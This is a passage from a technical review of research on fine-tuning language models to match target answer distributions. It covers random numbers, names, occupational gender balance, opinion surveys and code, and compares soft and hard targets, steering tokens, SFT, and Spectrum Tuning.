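For first names, the target was a sample of 200 names from American birth records. In 1,000 requests, the trained models gave 442 to 490 different names, compared with 129 to 225 before training. A random sample of 1,000 from the records had 714. Most of the names the trained models gave were not among the 200 in the target, so the models had not simply memorized the list. Their entropy was between 5.69 and 5.83, while a model that only repeated the 200 examples could not have exceeded $\ln 200$, or 5.30. The sample of 1,000 from the records had an entropy of 6.43.

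The effect carried over to requests that were not in the training data. Llama-2, trained on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, answered almost uniformly when asked in new words for a number from 1 to 45. For ranges far from the training data, such as 154 to 204, its answers were still much more spread out than before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues then set up six tasks (first names, countries, fruits, dates, numbers and occupations) and tested models on each task after training them on the other five. The number of different answers rose in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The researchers had thought of only 17 occupations beginning with A, but Llama-2 came up with "aromatherapist" without having trained on that task. Models improved noticeably less on countries and fruits when they had not trained on them.

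In the most practical test, Llama-2 generated a synthetic dataset of 1,000 short biographies of fictional people. It did this first without extra training, then after training on the six tasks, and finally after training on 210 made-up sets of personal details in which gender, birth year and birthplace were roughly balanced.

| Llama-2, 1,000 biographies | Women | Most common first name | Most common birth year |
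|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 966 | Evelyn, 284 | 1985, 764 |
| Trained on the six tasks | 762 | Luna, 32 | 1985, 211 |
| Trained on balanced details | 487 | Hava, 14 | 1921, 39 |

Training on names, fruits and numbers gave the model's biographies about four times as many different first names and three times as many birthplaces, although none of the training examples was a biography. But 76% of the people were still women, and a fifth were still born in 1985. Practice on other tasks had weakened the model's preferences, but it included no information about what share of the people should be women. Only the version trained on balanced details produced the right share. Its descriptions of people's achievements also stayed varied, even though its training data had left achievements out.

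Zhang and colleagues checked for side effects with MT-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model grades, and found minimal differences. MT-Bench is a coarse check, and later work with more specific tests found clear losses.

### Building the target one token at a time

In most of these tasks, the target distribution was uniform or close to it, so a model could do well by learning to spread its answers more evenly. Baldelli and colleagues trained on a much wider range of distributions. Each prompt asks for one random number from a named distribution with stated parameters, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, so the right answer frequencies depend on the prompt.

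They compare two ways of presenting the target. With *soft targets*, they compute the right probability of every possible next token and train the model to match those probabilities. To turn a distribution over answers into a distribution over tokens, they use a *trie*, a tree in which answers that begin with the same tokens share a path.

Suppose the model should choose uniformly among 1, 2 and 10, and that each digit is one token. The answer 1 is the beginning of the answer 10, so each answer also needs a token that marks its end. Otherwise, the string "1" would contain the probability of both. The trie then has four points at which the model has to choose a token:

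| Tokens so far | Target for the next token |
|---|---|
| none | "1" with 2/3, "2" with 1/3 |
| "1" | end with 1/2, "0" with 1/2 |
| "2" | end with 1 |
| "1", "0" | end with 1 |

Two of the three answers (1, 2 and 10) start with "1", so the first token should be "1" two thirds of the time. After a "1", the model should stop half the time and add a zero half the time. Multiplying the probabilities at each step gives $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac13$ for 1, $\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12\cdot1=\tfrac13$ for 10, and $\tfrac13\cdot1=\tfrac13$ for 2. A model that picked evenly between the two possible first digits would answer 2 half the time, and 1 and 10 a quarter of the time each.

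In general, if $P(y)$ is the target probability of answer $y$, the target for token $v$ after the tokens $s$ is

$$q(v\mid s)=\frac{\text{total } P(y) \text{ of answers that begin with } s \text{ followed by } v}{\text{total } P(y) \text{ of answers that begin with } s}.$$

At each point, the loss is the forward KL from $q$ to the model's next-token probabilities. To train on a prompt, Baldelli and colleagues draw an answer from the target and average this loss over the points on its path. In the example, the model that splits the first digit evenly has a KL of 0.057 at the first point and zero everywhere else, and its forward KL over whole answers is also 0.057. In general, the token-level KLs add up to the forward KL between the answer distributions if each point is weighted by how often the target passes through it. Soft targets therefore have the same optimum as the 2024 loss.

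With *hard targets*, the drawn answer is itself the training example. If the draw is 10, the loss is

$$-\ln p_\theta(\text{"1"})-\ln p_\theta(\text{"0"}\mid\text{"1"})-\ln p_\theta(\text{end}\mid\text{"1","0"}),$$

divided by the number of tokens. This pushes the model toward adding a zero after "1". If the next draw is 1, the training pushes it toward stopping there. No single example contains the information that the two should be equally likely, and the model can learn it only from many draws. The soft-target version conveys it every time the path passes that point. Baldelli and colleagues therefore gave the hard-target version 16 fresh answers per prompt in each of two passes through the data, which took 1,988 training steps compared with 189 for soft targets. Hard targets are much simpler to set up, though, because they need only samples and ordinary SFT software.

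Distributions such as the normal have infinitely many possible values, so both versions first divide the range into a finite number of bins and write the values to five decimal places. Values beyond the outermost bins count toward those bins. This is harmless for most distributions, but it distorts those in which extreme values are common.

### How close the numbers come

Baldelli and colleagues trained models on 24 families of distributions, using 1,988 combinations of family and parameters, and kept another 12 families for testing. Some test families resemble the training ones, such as a normal distribution cut off at both ends. Others are quite different, such as a mixture with four peaks at locations given in the prompt. No training family had more than one peak inside its range. The researchers also tested the 24 training families with parameters outside the training range. The models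 were five sizes of Qwen3, four of Google's Gemma 3, two of Meta's Llama 3.2, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, ranging from 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. Each model answered each test prompt 1,000 times, without reasoning beforehand.

The main measure is the Wasserstein distance divided by the width of the range containing the middle 90% of the target. An error of 0.1 means that the samples would have to move by a tenth of that range on average to match the target. The published figures are medians over the families. Training on either kind of target typically cut the error to between a quarter and a half of its original value. The table shows five of the twelve models, with results for the original model first, then for soft targets, then for hard targets. The last two columns show results on tests unrelated to numbers.

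| Model | Error on new families | Different answers in 100 open requests | NoveltyBench utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.31 → 0.24 / 0.21 | 57 → 45 / 46 | 2.64 → 1.65 / 2.04 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 → 0.10 / 0.12 | 11 → 49 / 36 | 3.39 → 4.10 / 3.85 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 → 0.10 / 0.12 | 6 → 40 / 30 | 2.27 → 2.86 / 2.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.17 → 0.20 / 0.19 | 36 → 19 / 18 | 3.39 → 3.13 / 3.18 |
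| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 → 0.15 / 0.11 | 36 → 73 / 77 | 3.79 → 2.18 / 2.62 |

These are large improvements, but the models still don't sample exactly. A perfect sampler would have an error of only about 0.01 in a test with 1,000 draws from a normal distribution. The models did better on familiar distribution families with new parameters, where Qwen3-14B had an error of 0.05 and GPT-OSS-20B, with hard targets, had a slightly lower one.

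The striking figure for Llama-3.2-3B is misleading because a single very large number can dominate the Wasserstein distance, and the untrained Llama models occasionally produced one. GPT-OSS-20B once produced a number of about $10^{31}$ when the target had an average of 1. For the same reason, Qwen3-0.6B with soft targets appears to get worse on new parameters, even though its share of valid answers rose from 3% to 96%. Forward KL is computed from token probabilities, so a stray sample cannot distort it, and it fell by roughly a factor of ten across the models.

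A model might also have learned to respond to the training template rather than to the distribution it describes. Baldelli and colleagues checked this by rewriting half of the held-out prompts as questions, writing the parameters in a different format, or adding an irrelevant sentence about the weather. For all 12 models, the trained version's worst result across the wordings was better than the original model's best.

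Soft and hard targets performed about equally well, but with very different amounts of training. When Baldelli and colleagues gave four models 2,016 steps of soft-target training, the results on numbers were statistically indistinguishable from those for hard targets, so the choice between them depends mostly on convenience and computing time. The researchers did not check whether hard targets would also work with a tenth of the steps. Neither version takes much computing time. Half of the soft-target runs took less than two minutes on four A100 processors.

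### From numbers to cities and quiz questions

Baldelli and colleagues next gave the models 102 prompts asking for a random city, animal, first name and so on, and sent each prompt 100 separate times. The models had trained only on numbers. For 8 of the 12 models, the share of distinct answers rose significantly with both kinds of target, usually two- to sevenfold. It fell for Qwen3-0.6B and both Llamas, all of which had given fairly varied answers to begin with.

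Another measure is the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the model's probability. With soft targets, the average rose from 3.5 to 536 for Qwen3-14B. It also rose from 29 to 86 for Llama-3.2-3B, even though that model's complete answers became more repetitive. A wide choice of first tokens is therefore not good evidence of varied answers, let alone correct frequencies.

The open requests had no numerical target, so these figures measure only how diffuse the answers became. The exception is the request for a random day of the week, where an even choice would give each day 14%. The original Qwen3-14B answered Wednesday 80% of the time. After training, its most common answer still came up about 40% of the time. The training clearly helped, but this is a poor result on a very simple task for a model that can now imitate an unfamiliar distribution of numbers quite well.

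Some of the new variety also depended on stopping the training early. After ten times as many steps of soft-target training, Qwen3-14B sampled numbers at least as accurately, but its median number of first tokens fell from 211 to 54 (the original model's was 2), and its NoveltyBench utility fell from 4.10 to 3.82.

NoveltyBench's utility score measures whether the additional answers are any good. It rose for eight models (all the Gemmas and all the Qwens except the smallest) and fell for Qwen3-0.6B, both Llamas and GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B gave 8.6 distinct answers out of ten, up from 5.1, but many of them were bad. When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, its hard-target version suggested a "Honda Escape Hybrid Convertible" and a "Chevrolet Ford Explorer", neither of which exists. Even the more successful Qwen3-14B, asked for an African capital, once wrongly answered that Lagos is the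 capital of Nigeria. The original models make such mistakes too, but they are a natural risk of spreading probability over options that a model used to avoid.

The final transfer test comes closer to distributional calibration. Each model wrote 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions, with instructions to distribute the correct answers evenly among A, B, C and D. This target is explicit, but it concerns one detail of a long reply. With soft targets, the total variation distance from an even split fell from 0.28 to 0.18 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.19 to 0.12 for Qwen3-4B, but rose from 0.07 to 0.19 for Llama-3.2-3B. Random variation alone would give about 0.02.

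GPT-OSS-20B reached 0.06, the best result, but only 21% of its replies were properly formatted questions, down from 100%. Qwen3-0.6B and the smaller Llama produced no usable questions with soft targets, though hard targets did less damage to the format in most models. The balance of the surviving questions can therefore be very misleading about whether the training worked. Baldelli and colleagues also report a total variation that counts each unusable reply as an error, and by that measure GPT-OSS-20B rose from 0.17 to 0.79.

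### Is training better than a higher temperature?

Changing the temperature requires no training, so it is a natural alternative to fine-tuning. Baldelli and colleagues sampled the original models at seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5. At a temperature of 3, Qwen3-14B's error on the held-out families fell from 0.25 to 0.21, still about twice the error of the trained versions at a temperature of 1. At that temperature of 3, no model gave valid numbers more than 30% of the time. Temperature doesn't change how tokens rank by probability, so it can reduce an unwanted preference but never reverse it. Even when they picked the best temperature for each prompt after seeing the results, the original model beat both trained versions only for Qwen3-0.6B. String Seed of Thought, a prompt that has the model write a random string and derive its answer from it, also helped only some models, and less than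 training did.

With soft targets, 11 of the 12 models predicted ordinary text as well as before training or better, and 10 of the 12 did so with hard targets. If training had merely flattened the models' probabilities, as a high temperature does, they would have become worse at this.

On the numerical distributions, the 2024 method improved three of the four models tested, but its forward KL remained 2.7 to 5.7 times as high as that of the new method, with seven times as many training steps. The new method had an advantage here because it had trained on similar prompts. On the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, which includes names and fruits, neither method trained on the task being tested. The 2024 method did better with Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-12B, and the new method did better with Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. So a few hundred everyday examples can prepare a model for everyday requests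 about as well as a large set of mathematical distributions.

### The cost in arithmetic

The numerical training most clearly harmed performance on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Baldelli and colleagues estimated each model's score on the full benchmark from a 100-problem subset. When a correct number anywhere in the reply earned credit, the average score across all 12 models fell from 0.65 to 0.53 with soft targets and to 0.55 with hard targets. Average scores for general knowledge and common sense stayed the same or rose slightly.

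The average conceals enormous differences between models. For four of them, Baldelli and colleagues also give the plain percentage of problems solved, including the versions with longer soft-target training:

| Model | Original | Soft, 189 steps | Soft, 2,016 steps | Hard, 1,988 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 48% | 69% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 86% | 90% | 89% | 88% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 89% | 90% | 86% |
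| GPT-OSS-20B | 62% | 2% | 3% | 3% |

With only 100 problems, differences of a few points are noise, so Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B showed no measurable loss. GPT-OSS-20B, however, lost almost all of its ability to solve these problems. Anyone who used this training on a new model would have to test it afterwards, because the effect on one model doesn't predict the effect on another.

Baldelli and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Every training example is a number with no reasoning before it, which may teach models to give short, direct answers. Models whose earlier training rewarded long reasoning would then stop writing out the steps that arithmetic requires. This fits GPT-OSS-20B well, since the training switched off its usual reasoning.

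It fits Qwen3-1.7B less well. If short examples were the whole problem, ten times as many steps with them should have done more damage, but the model that had lost 21 points after 189 steps had lost nothing after 2,016. There was only one training run for each version, so luck may have played a part. The explanation could be tested by mixing worked arithmetic problems into the training data. Baldelli and colleagues leave this kind of safeguard to future work. (Spreading answers can also reduce accuracy for more general reasons, which have little to do with the length of the examples.)

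### Occupations, gender and sentiment

Random numbers are convenient to train on, but developers are more likely to care how often a model makes the nurse in a story a woman. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, trained models to match target frequencies of this kind for 39 occupations in the United Kingdom and the United States. For gender, the target was either the real proportions from official statistics or an even split. For race (five categories) and sentiment (positive, negative or neutral), it was always an even split.

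The method adds a *steering token* to the start of every reply, one for each value of the attribute. For instance, "0" could stand for a man and "1" for a woman. The first of two losses is the forward KL from the target to the model's probabilities for these tokens. If 96% of the people in an occupation are men, training pushes the probability of the "man" token toward 96%. Because the model makes the choice in a single token, the method doesn't need a trie.

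The second loss makes the text agree with the token. It uses *Kahneman-Tversky optimization* (KTO), a method that learns from separate examples of desirable and undesirable replies. For each reply $y$, it computes $R=\ln\big(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much more probable the reply is than under the reference model. A desirable reply contributes $1-\sigma(\beta(R-z_0))$ to the loss and an undesirable one contributes $1-\sigma(\beta(z_0-R))$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, $z_0$ is the model's average drift from the reference, and $\beta$ was 0.1. Each desirable reply consists of a steering token drawn in the target proportions and a text that matches it. Each undesirable reply consists of a different token and a text that matches that different token. To answer a request, the software samples a steering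 token and the model continues from there.

Jiang and colleagues measure the average absolute difference between the target share of each attribute value and its share in 100 runs. For two genders, this is the same as total variation. The scale differs between attributes, though. Under an even target, a model that always gives the same answer has an error of 0.50 for gender, 0.44 for sentiment and only 0.32 for race. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B had 0.319 for race, so it gave practically one answer per occupation. These are the averages over all the attributes and targets:

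| Model | Untrained | Target stated in prompt | SFT | DPO | Steering tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Ordinary SFT on examples in the right proportions, which amounts to training with hard targets, achieved most of the improvement. Steering tokens did better still, but only slightly for Llama-3.1-8B. When the target was an even split of genders in British occupations, both Qwen models reached an error of about 0.05. A perfectly balanced model would typically show an error of 0.04 by chance in 100 runs, so further improvement would be hard to detect.

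Writing the desired percentages into the prompt made the average error slightly worse for all four models. This makes sense because the model handles each request separately. If it is told that 90% of the replies should be about men but cannot draw at random, its best single answer is about a man every time.

DPO did even worse. With an even gender target, its error was 0.50 for every model in both countries, meaning it produced only one gender for each occupation. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to DPO's tendency to converge on a single best answer. That can't be the entire explanation, because the preferences were evenly divided and the DPO optimum would have kept the reference model's odds. The collapse suggests that training was unstable. Jiang and colleagues also saw errors of 0.50 in some cases when they combined their steering-token loss with DPO instead of KTO, and they suggest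 that DPO pushes the two replies in each pair too far apart.

Models trained on British occupations and tested on the largely different American ones had an error of 0.08 to 0.10 for real proportions, about as low as on familiar occupations. For even proportions, the two Llama models did better with plain SFT.

The method largely failed to balance the gender of characters in stories, where it would be most useful. Models wrote about a day in the life of someone in a given occupation, and a second model judged the character's gender. Under an even target, the error stayed between 0.31 and 0.38, almost exactly what it was without training, and neither SFT nor DPO did appreciably better. Sentiment in stories was easier to control. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the error fell from 0.30 to 0.13. Jiang and colleagues suspect that associations between gender and occupation re-emerge over a long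 text.

The side effects were small. Qwen2.5-7B solved 81% of GSM8K problems before and after training, and its instruction-following score fell from 68% to 65%. Its general-knowledge score was also unchanged, but at 27% it was already close to chance and had little room to fall. The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B may be due to differences between the models or in the strength of the training, since Jiang and colleagues used a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, 200 times smaller than that of Baldelli and colleagues.

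### When to use a random-number generator

If the target distribution is written down and someone needs exact draws from it, a random-number generator takes less compute than fine-tuning and has no error, as Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge. It is better to have a program roll the dice, draw the marbles and choose which of four servers to inspect. If the model has to make the choice itself, the software can put a random number into the prompt. The larger models that Gu and colleagues tested could convert that number into a correct draw.

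The same solution can be used for some of the harder tasks above. A developer who wants correct answers distributed evenly among four positions can draw a letter at random, such as C, and ask for a question whose correct answer is C. Someone who wants half of the nurses to be men can draw the gender first and include it in the request for a story. With the steering tokens of Jiang and colleagues, a program could draw the token from the known target, and training would only have to teach the model to write text that matches the token. The model's probabilities for the tokens would then matter only for occupations without a stated target.

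A generator can't name a random city until someone has listed the cities and decided how often each should appear. Developers also can't anticipate every request where users will want variety. Fine-tuning is useful in these cases because it works with an incomplete list. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on 200 first names also gave hundreds of others.

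## Does fine-tuning on many human answers restore their spread?

When a model has to answer as a population would, researchers don't know the target probabilities and only have answers from some members of the population. They can use each answer as a training example, as Baldelli and colleagues did with draws from known distributions, which they used as hard targets. Skobelev and colleagues studied whether ordinary SFT on such answers reproduces the population's variety, and how many answers it takes.

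A small sample tends to look less varied than the population it comes from. Suppose a population divides evenly among three answers, and six people respond. The counts might be 4, 1 and 1. A model that copied these shares would have a collision probability of 0.50, while the population's is 0.33. Averaged over all possible samples of $n$ people, copying the observed shares gives a collision ratio of

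$$1+\frac{N-1}{n},$$

where $N$ is the population's number of effective choices, or one divided by its collision probability. For six people and three equally common answers, the ratio is 1.33. If there are 100 equally common answers, it is almost 3 for 50 people and 1.10 for 1,000.

### Why the error can go either way

A language model doesn't keep a separate tally for each question. It starts with preferences of its own, and what it learns from one prompt changes its answers to others, so it can also end up too varied. To separate these effects, imagine training the model many times, each time on a fresh sample. Let $p$ be the target, $q$ the answer distribution after one training run, and $b$ the bias, meaning the average of $q$ over all the runs minus $p$. For each answer, the average of $q^2$ is the square of the average, $(p+b)^2$, plus the variance of $q$ between runs. Expanding the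 square and adding up over the answers gives

$$\text{average of}\sum q^2\;-\;\sum p^2\;=\;\underbrace{\sum \text{variance of } q}_{\text{never negative}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum b^2}_{\text{never negative}}\;+\;\underbrace{2\sum p\,b}_{\text{either sign}} .$$

Skobelev and colleagues call the last term the alignment between the target and the bias. It is positive when the bias adds probability to answers that are already common, and negative when it takes probability away from them. For a target of 70/30, which has a collision probability of 0.58, the terms work out as follows:

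| Result of training | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the runs end at 90/10, half at 50/50 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Every run ends at 90/10 | 0 | 0.08 | +0.16 | 0.82 |
| Every run ends at 50/50 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.16 | 0.50 |

So SFT has no built-in direction of error, which is the paper's first main claim. The first row does lean toward collapse, however. The variance is never negative, so an unbiased learner can only err in that direction on average.

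The second claim is that the error has to shrink as the model gets closer to the target. The proof of the bound mentioned earlier, that the collision gap is at most the square root of the forward KL, is short. Let $P$ be the distribution of pairs of independent answers from the target, and $Q$ the distribution of pairs from the model. A collision probability is the probability that a pair matches. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, so the two collision probabilities differ by at most the total variation between $P$ and $Q$. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits this total variation to the square root of half the KL divergence. Since the two answers in a pair are independent, the KL divergence for pairs is twice the one for single answers, and the factors of two cancel:

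$$\Big|\sum p^2-\sum q^2\Big|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}\;=\;\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}.$$

SFT lowers an estimate of this KL divergence, so enough data and successful training must eventually produce the right amount of variety. Until then, the usefulness of the bound depends on the question. If the forward KL is 0.01, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. On an evenly divided yes/no question, that limits the collision ratio to at most 1.2, and the ratio can't fall below 1 because no yes/no distribution is more varied than 50/50. With 200 equally common first names, the same bound allows a ratio as high as 21. The bound is even weaker for long texts, because KL divergence adds up over the tokens, and once the total reaches 1 the bound allows any gap between the collision probabilities.

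### Twenty thousand small models

Measuring the variance term requires repeating the training, so Skobelev and colleagues invented two artificial languages whose next-token probabilities they knew exactly. For each language, they trained 100 small transformers (the neural networks used in language models) at each of 100 sample sizes, or 10,000 models per language.

The models for the first language started from random weights, so at first they spread their probability thinly over a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens, and their collision ratio was about 0.24. They were still over-dispersed after training on the smallest sample, 32,000 sequences. At most of the larger sample sizes, the variance and squared bias outweighed the negative alignment term, and the models were somewhat collapsed.

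The models for the second language first learned to favor 32 common tokens out of 50,000, which gave them a starting ratio of about 5.2. With 500 training sequences, the ratio was still about 4.5. Most of this excess came from variance, meaning different runs favored different tokens. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and it never made up more than 31% of the excess.

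Errors therefore occur in both directions, but over-dispersion remained after training only in the first language and only with very little data. This is stronger evidence for the algebra than for the idea that SFT is neutral in practice. The two experiments differed in language and model size as well as starting point, so they can't isolate the effect of the starting point.

### Three opinion surveys

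The survey experiment used 376 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), 44 from the American National Election Studies (ANES), and 53 from the World Values Survey (WVS), with WVS respondents in 22 countries. Skobelev and colleagues grouped the respondents by characteristics such as age, sex, education, and region or country. Each prompt contained a description of a member of one group, a survey question, and an instruction to answer with one letter. The model was trained to give the letter that a real member of the group had chosen.

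They measured human variety by computing how often two different people from the same group gave the same answer. They did this for every combination of question and group with at least 60 respondents, including 18,270 in the GSS alone. For the models, they took the probabilities of the listed letters and rescaled them to add up to one, so replies outside the list don't count against a model here.

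The table gives the median collision ratio before training and after training on all the data, which ranged from 1.5 to 4.7 million answers. For Qwen3.5-2B, the middle figure is the worst value during training.

| Model | GSS | WVS | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |
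| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 → 2.22 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.39 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.34 → 1.01 |

Three of the four models started with roughly a third to two thirds as many effective choices as people have. Qwen3.5-2B started with about the right number, lost more than half of them on the GSS early in training, and then recovered. Training on a small dataset can therefore make a model's spread worse. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model's median ratio of its effective choices to people's stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 on every survey.

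Three thousand examples from the GSS is surprisingly few. It amounts to eight per question and one for every six combinations of question and group in the test, so for most combinations the model had never seen an answer from that group to that question. It can't have learned each distribution by counting answers, so it must have learned something more general, perhaps how divided people usually are on questions of this kind.

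### Variety came back before accuracy

A median collision ratio of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing the temperature can produce it without any training. Skobelev and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns six answers probabilities of 50%, 25%, 12%, 7%, 4% and 2%, when the target probabilities are 30%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 25% and 30%. At a temperature of about 1.5, this model's collision ratio is 1, but 43 of every 100 answers would still have to change to match the target.

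The untrained Qwen3.5-2B is a real example of this. Its median collision ratio on the GSS was 0.99, yet no untrained model had a median total variation below 0.32 on any survey. This means that for a typical question and group, at least 32 of every 100 answers would have to change to match people's answers. Its collision probability was also typically off by at least 0.07. The model was too repetitive on some questions and too varied on others, and the median ratio fell in between.

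Fortunately, Skobelev and colleagues also compared the distributions answer by answer. These are the ranges of the medians across all twelve combinations of model and survey:

| Median over questions and groups | Before training | After training on all data |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.32 to 0.76 | 0.06 to 0.11 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.07 to 0.38 | 0.003 to 0.012 |
| Forward KL | 0.29 to 8.2 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
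| Error in collision probability | 0.07 to 0.63 | 0.02 to 0.03 |

With enough data, plain SFT restored the frequencies as well as the variety, but the frequencies needed much more data. Total variation kept falling almost without interruption as the amount of data grew, long after the median collision ratio had settled near 1. Someone who stopped at 3,000 examples because the ratio looked right would have a model with about the right amount of disagreement but less accurate shares for each answer than further training data would have given.

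The targets in this table include people whose answers were in the training data, so Skobelev and colleagues repeated the comparison with respondents who had played no part in training or in deciding when to stop it. The median collision ratios were 1.03 to 1.08, so the right variety was not a result of memorizing individuals. Median total variation was much higher, at 0.19 to 0.28, but this comparison included groups with as few as five respondents. If five people answer a yes/no question on which opinion is evenly divided, their answers will differ from 50/50 by 0.19 on average, so even a perfect model would get a similar score.

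The models were tested on new people, but not on new questions. Predicting how a group would answer a question that is missing from the training data is harder. The largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, so the figure of 3,000 examples may not apply to larger ones.

### Computer programs

For code, Skobelev and colleagues scored similarity by program structure. They turned each program into a tree of its operations, ignoring comments and variable names, and counted the changes needed to turn one tree into the other. They then divided this count by the total number of nodes in both trees and subtracted the result from 1. For example, two human-written programs that test whether one number divides another differed by 2 changes and had 68 nodes in total, so their similarity was 0.97.

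The training data were human solutions to programming problems from the CodeNet collection. Before training, the two Gemma models wrote programs that were more alike than people's, with median ratios of 1.04 and 1.64. The two Qwen models wrote programs that were less alike than people's, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84. Training on all the data brought the Gemma models to 0.97 and the Qwen models to 0.92 and 1.00. This is the best evidence that SFT can correct too much variety as well as too little.

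The programming experiment is less solid than the survey evidence. One Qwen model initially wrote valid Python in only 13.5% of its replies, and the measure ignores the rest, so the model's starting ratio describes an unusual minority of its output. The models also ran with different default settings; for example, Qwen3.5-4B reasons before it answers, but Qwen3.5-2B does not. The human programs had all passed the contest's tests, whereas the models' programs only had to be valid Python. The experiment therefore shows that the structure of the models' programs became about as varied as that of people's programs, but not how varied the correct ones were.

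### Spectrum Tuning: learning to match new distributions

All these models learned distributions found in their training data. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to train the more general skill of producing the right distribution for a new task from a description, a few examples, or both.

They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. Many tasks consist of one person's judgments, such as opinion survey answers, Netflix film ratings, or opinions about which comments are hateful. Others are lists of interchangeable items, such as haiku and baby names, or random draws from coins, card decks and mathematical distributions. About 39,000 training sequences came from these tasks, and the test tasks came from separate sources.

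Each sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by several outputs in random order. An output may have an input before it, such as the survey question the person was answering. Sorensen and colleagues train with ordinary cross-entropy on the outputs only, and they go through the data once so that the model doesn't memorize the outputs. In a fifth of the sequences, they leave out the description, and the model has to work out the task from the examples.

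Suppose the outputs are described as flips of a biased coin, and the coins in the training data are equally likely to have any bias. Before the first flip, the model's best prediction is 50/50. If the first three flips are heads, its best prediction is an 80% chance of a fourth. Training on the first output in each sequence therefore teaches the model to cover all the possibilities in the right proportions. Training on the later outputs teaches it to adjust to the examples it has seen, an ability Sorensen and colleagues call *in-context steerability*.

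They applied the method to the base versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, then compared the resulting models with the original base models and with the companies' own instruction-tuned versions.

One test of steerability had models predict a person's answers to the World Values Survey from that person's earlier answers. All three versions of Gemma were right between 40% and 43% of the time, but they differed greatly in how much probability they gave to the person's actual answer. The geometric average of that probability was about 26% for the Spectrum-tuned model, 22% for the base model and less than 2% for the instruction-tuned model, which was usually very confident in a single answer.

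Across a wider set of tasks, instruction tuning reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. But on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Apparently, instruction-tuned models can use examples in a prompt but have trouble letting them override their usual answer. Spectrum Tuning mostly preserved the base model's ability to do this. On multiple-choice tests, its accuracy was about the same in 10 of 15 comparisons, better in 3 and worse in 2, though its probabilities were better in 14.

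**Coverage.** Each model answered each of 22 prompts 100 times, and a program counted the different valid answers. The table gives averages over the three model families, along with the results for matching target distributions.

| Average over three models | Spectrum-tuned | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid different answers, description only | 36.7 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Valid different answers, three examples only | 42.1 | 37.2 | 21.5 |
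| Valid different answers, both | 49.2 | 44.2 | 20.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from target | 0.069 | 0.083 | 0.228 |

Without examples, base models mostly failed to give valid answers, and instruction-tuned models kept repeating the same few. Spectrum-tuned models gave valid answers more than 60% of the time, and about half of those were distinct. Even with the best temperature chosen for each model, Spectrum-tuned models gave more distinct valid answers than either alternative in eight of nine settings.

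Human raters found a similar advantage for Gemma on the hand-written prompts from NoveltyBench. On a second set of prompts, the Spectrum-tuned model did no better than the base model, possibly because many of these prompts specified a length or format that the tuned model failed to follow.

**Distributional alignment** is what this report calls distributional calibration. On seven datasets not used in training, Spectrum Tuning came closer to the target than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, did about equally well in 10, and worse in 1. The clearest gains were on draws from an urn whose contents the prompt described, a task much like the bag of marbles that GPT-4o handled badly. The divergence there was 0.02 to 0.05 for the Spectrum-tuned models, 0.06 to 0.12 for the base models, and 0.09 to 0.20 for the instruction-tuned models.

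The averages understate the Spectrum-tuned models' practical advantage over base models, because Sorensen and colleagues rescaled the probabilities to cover only the valid answers before comparing them. Before this rescaling, the base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the Spectrum-tuned models put more than 90% on them.

Still, training the general skill works much less well than training on the questions themselves. On survey questions from many countries, the Spectrum-tuned models had divergences of 0.08 to 0.09, compared with 0.09 to 0.11 for the base models. The models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on a survey's own questions reached 0.012 or less, though the surveys and models were different.

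### What made Spectrum Tuning work, and what it cost

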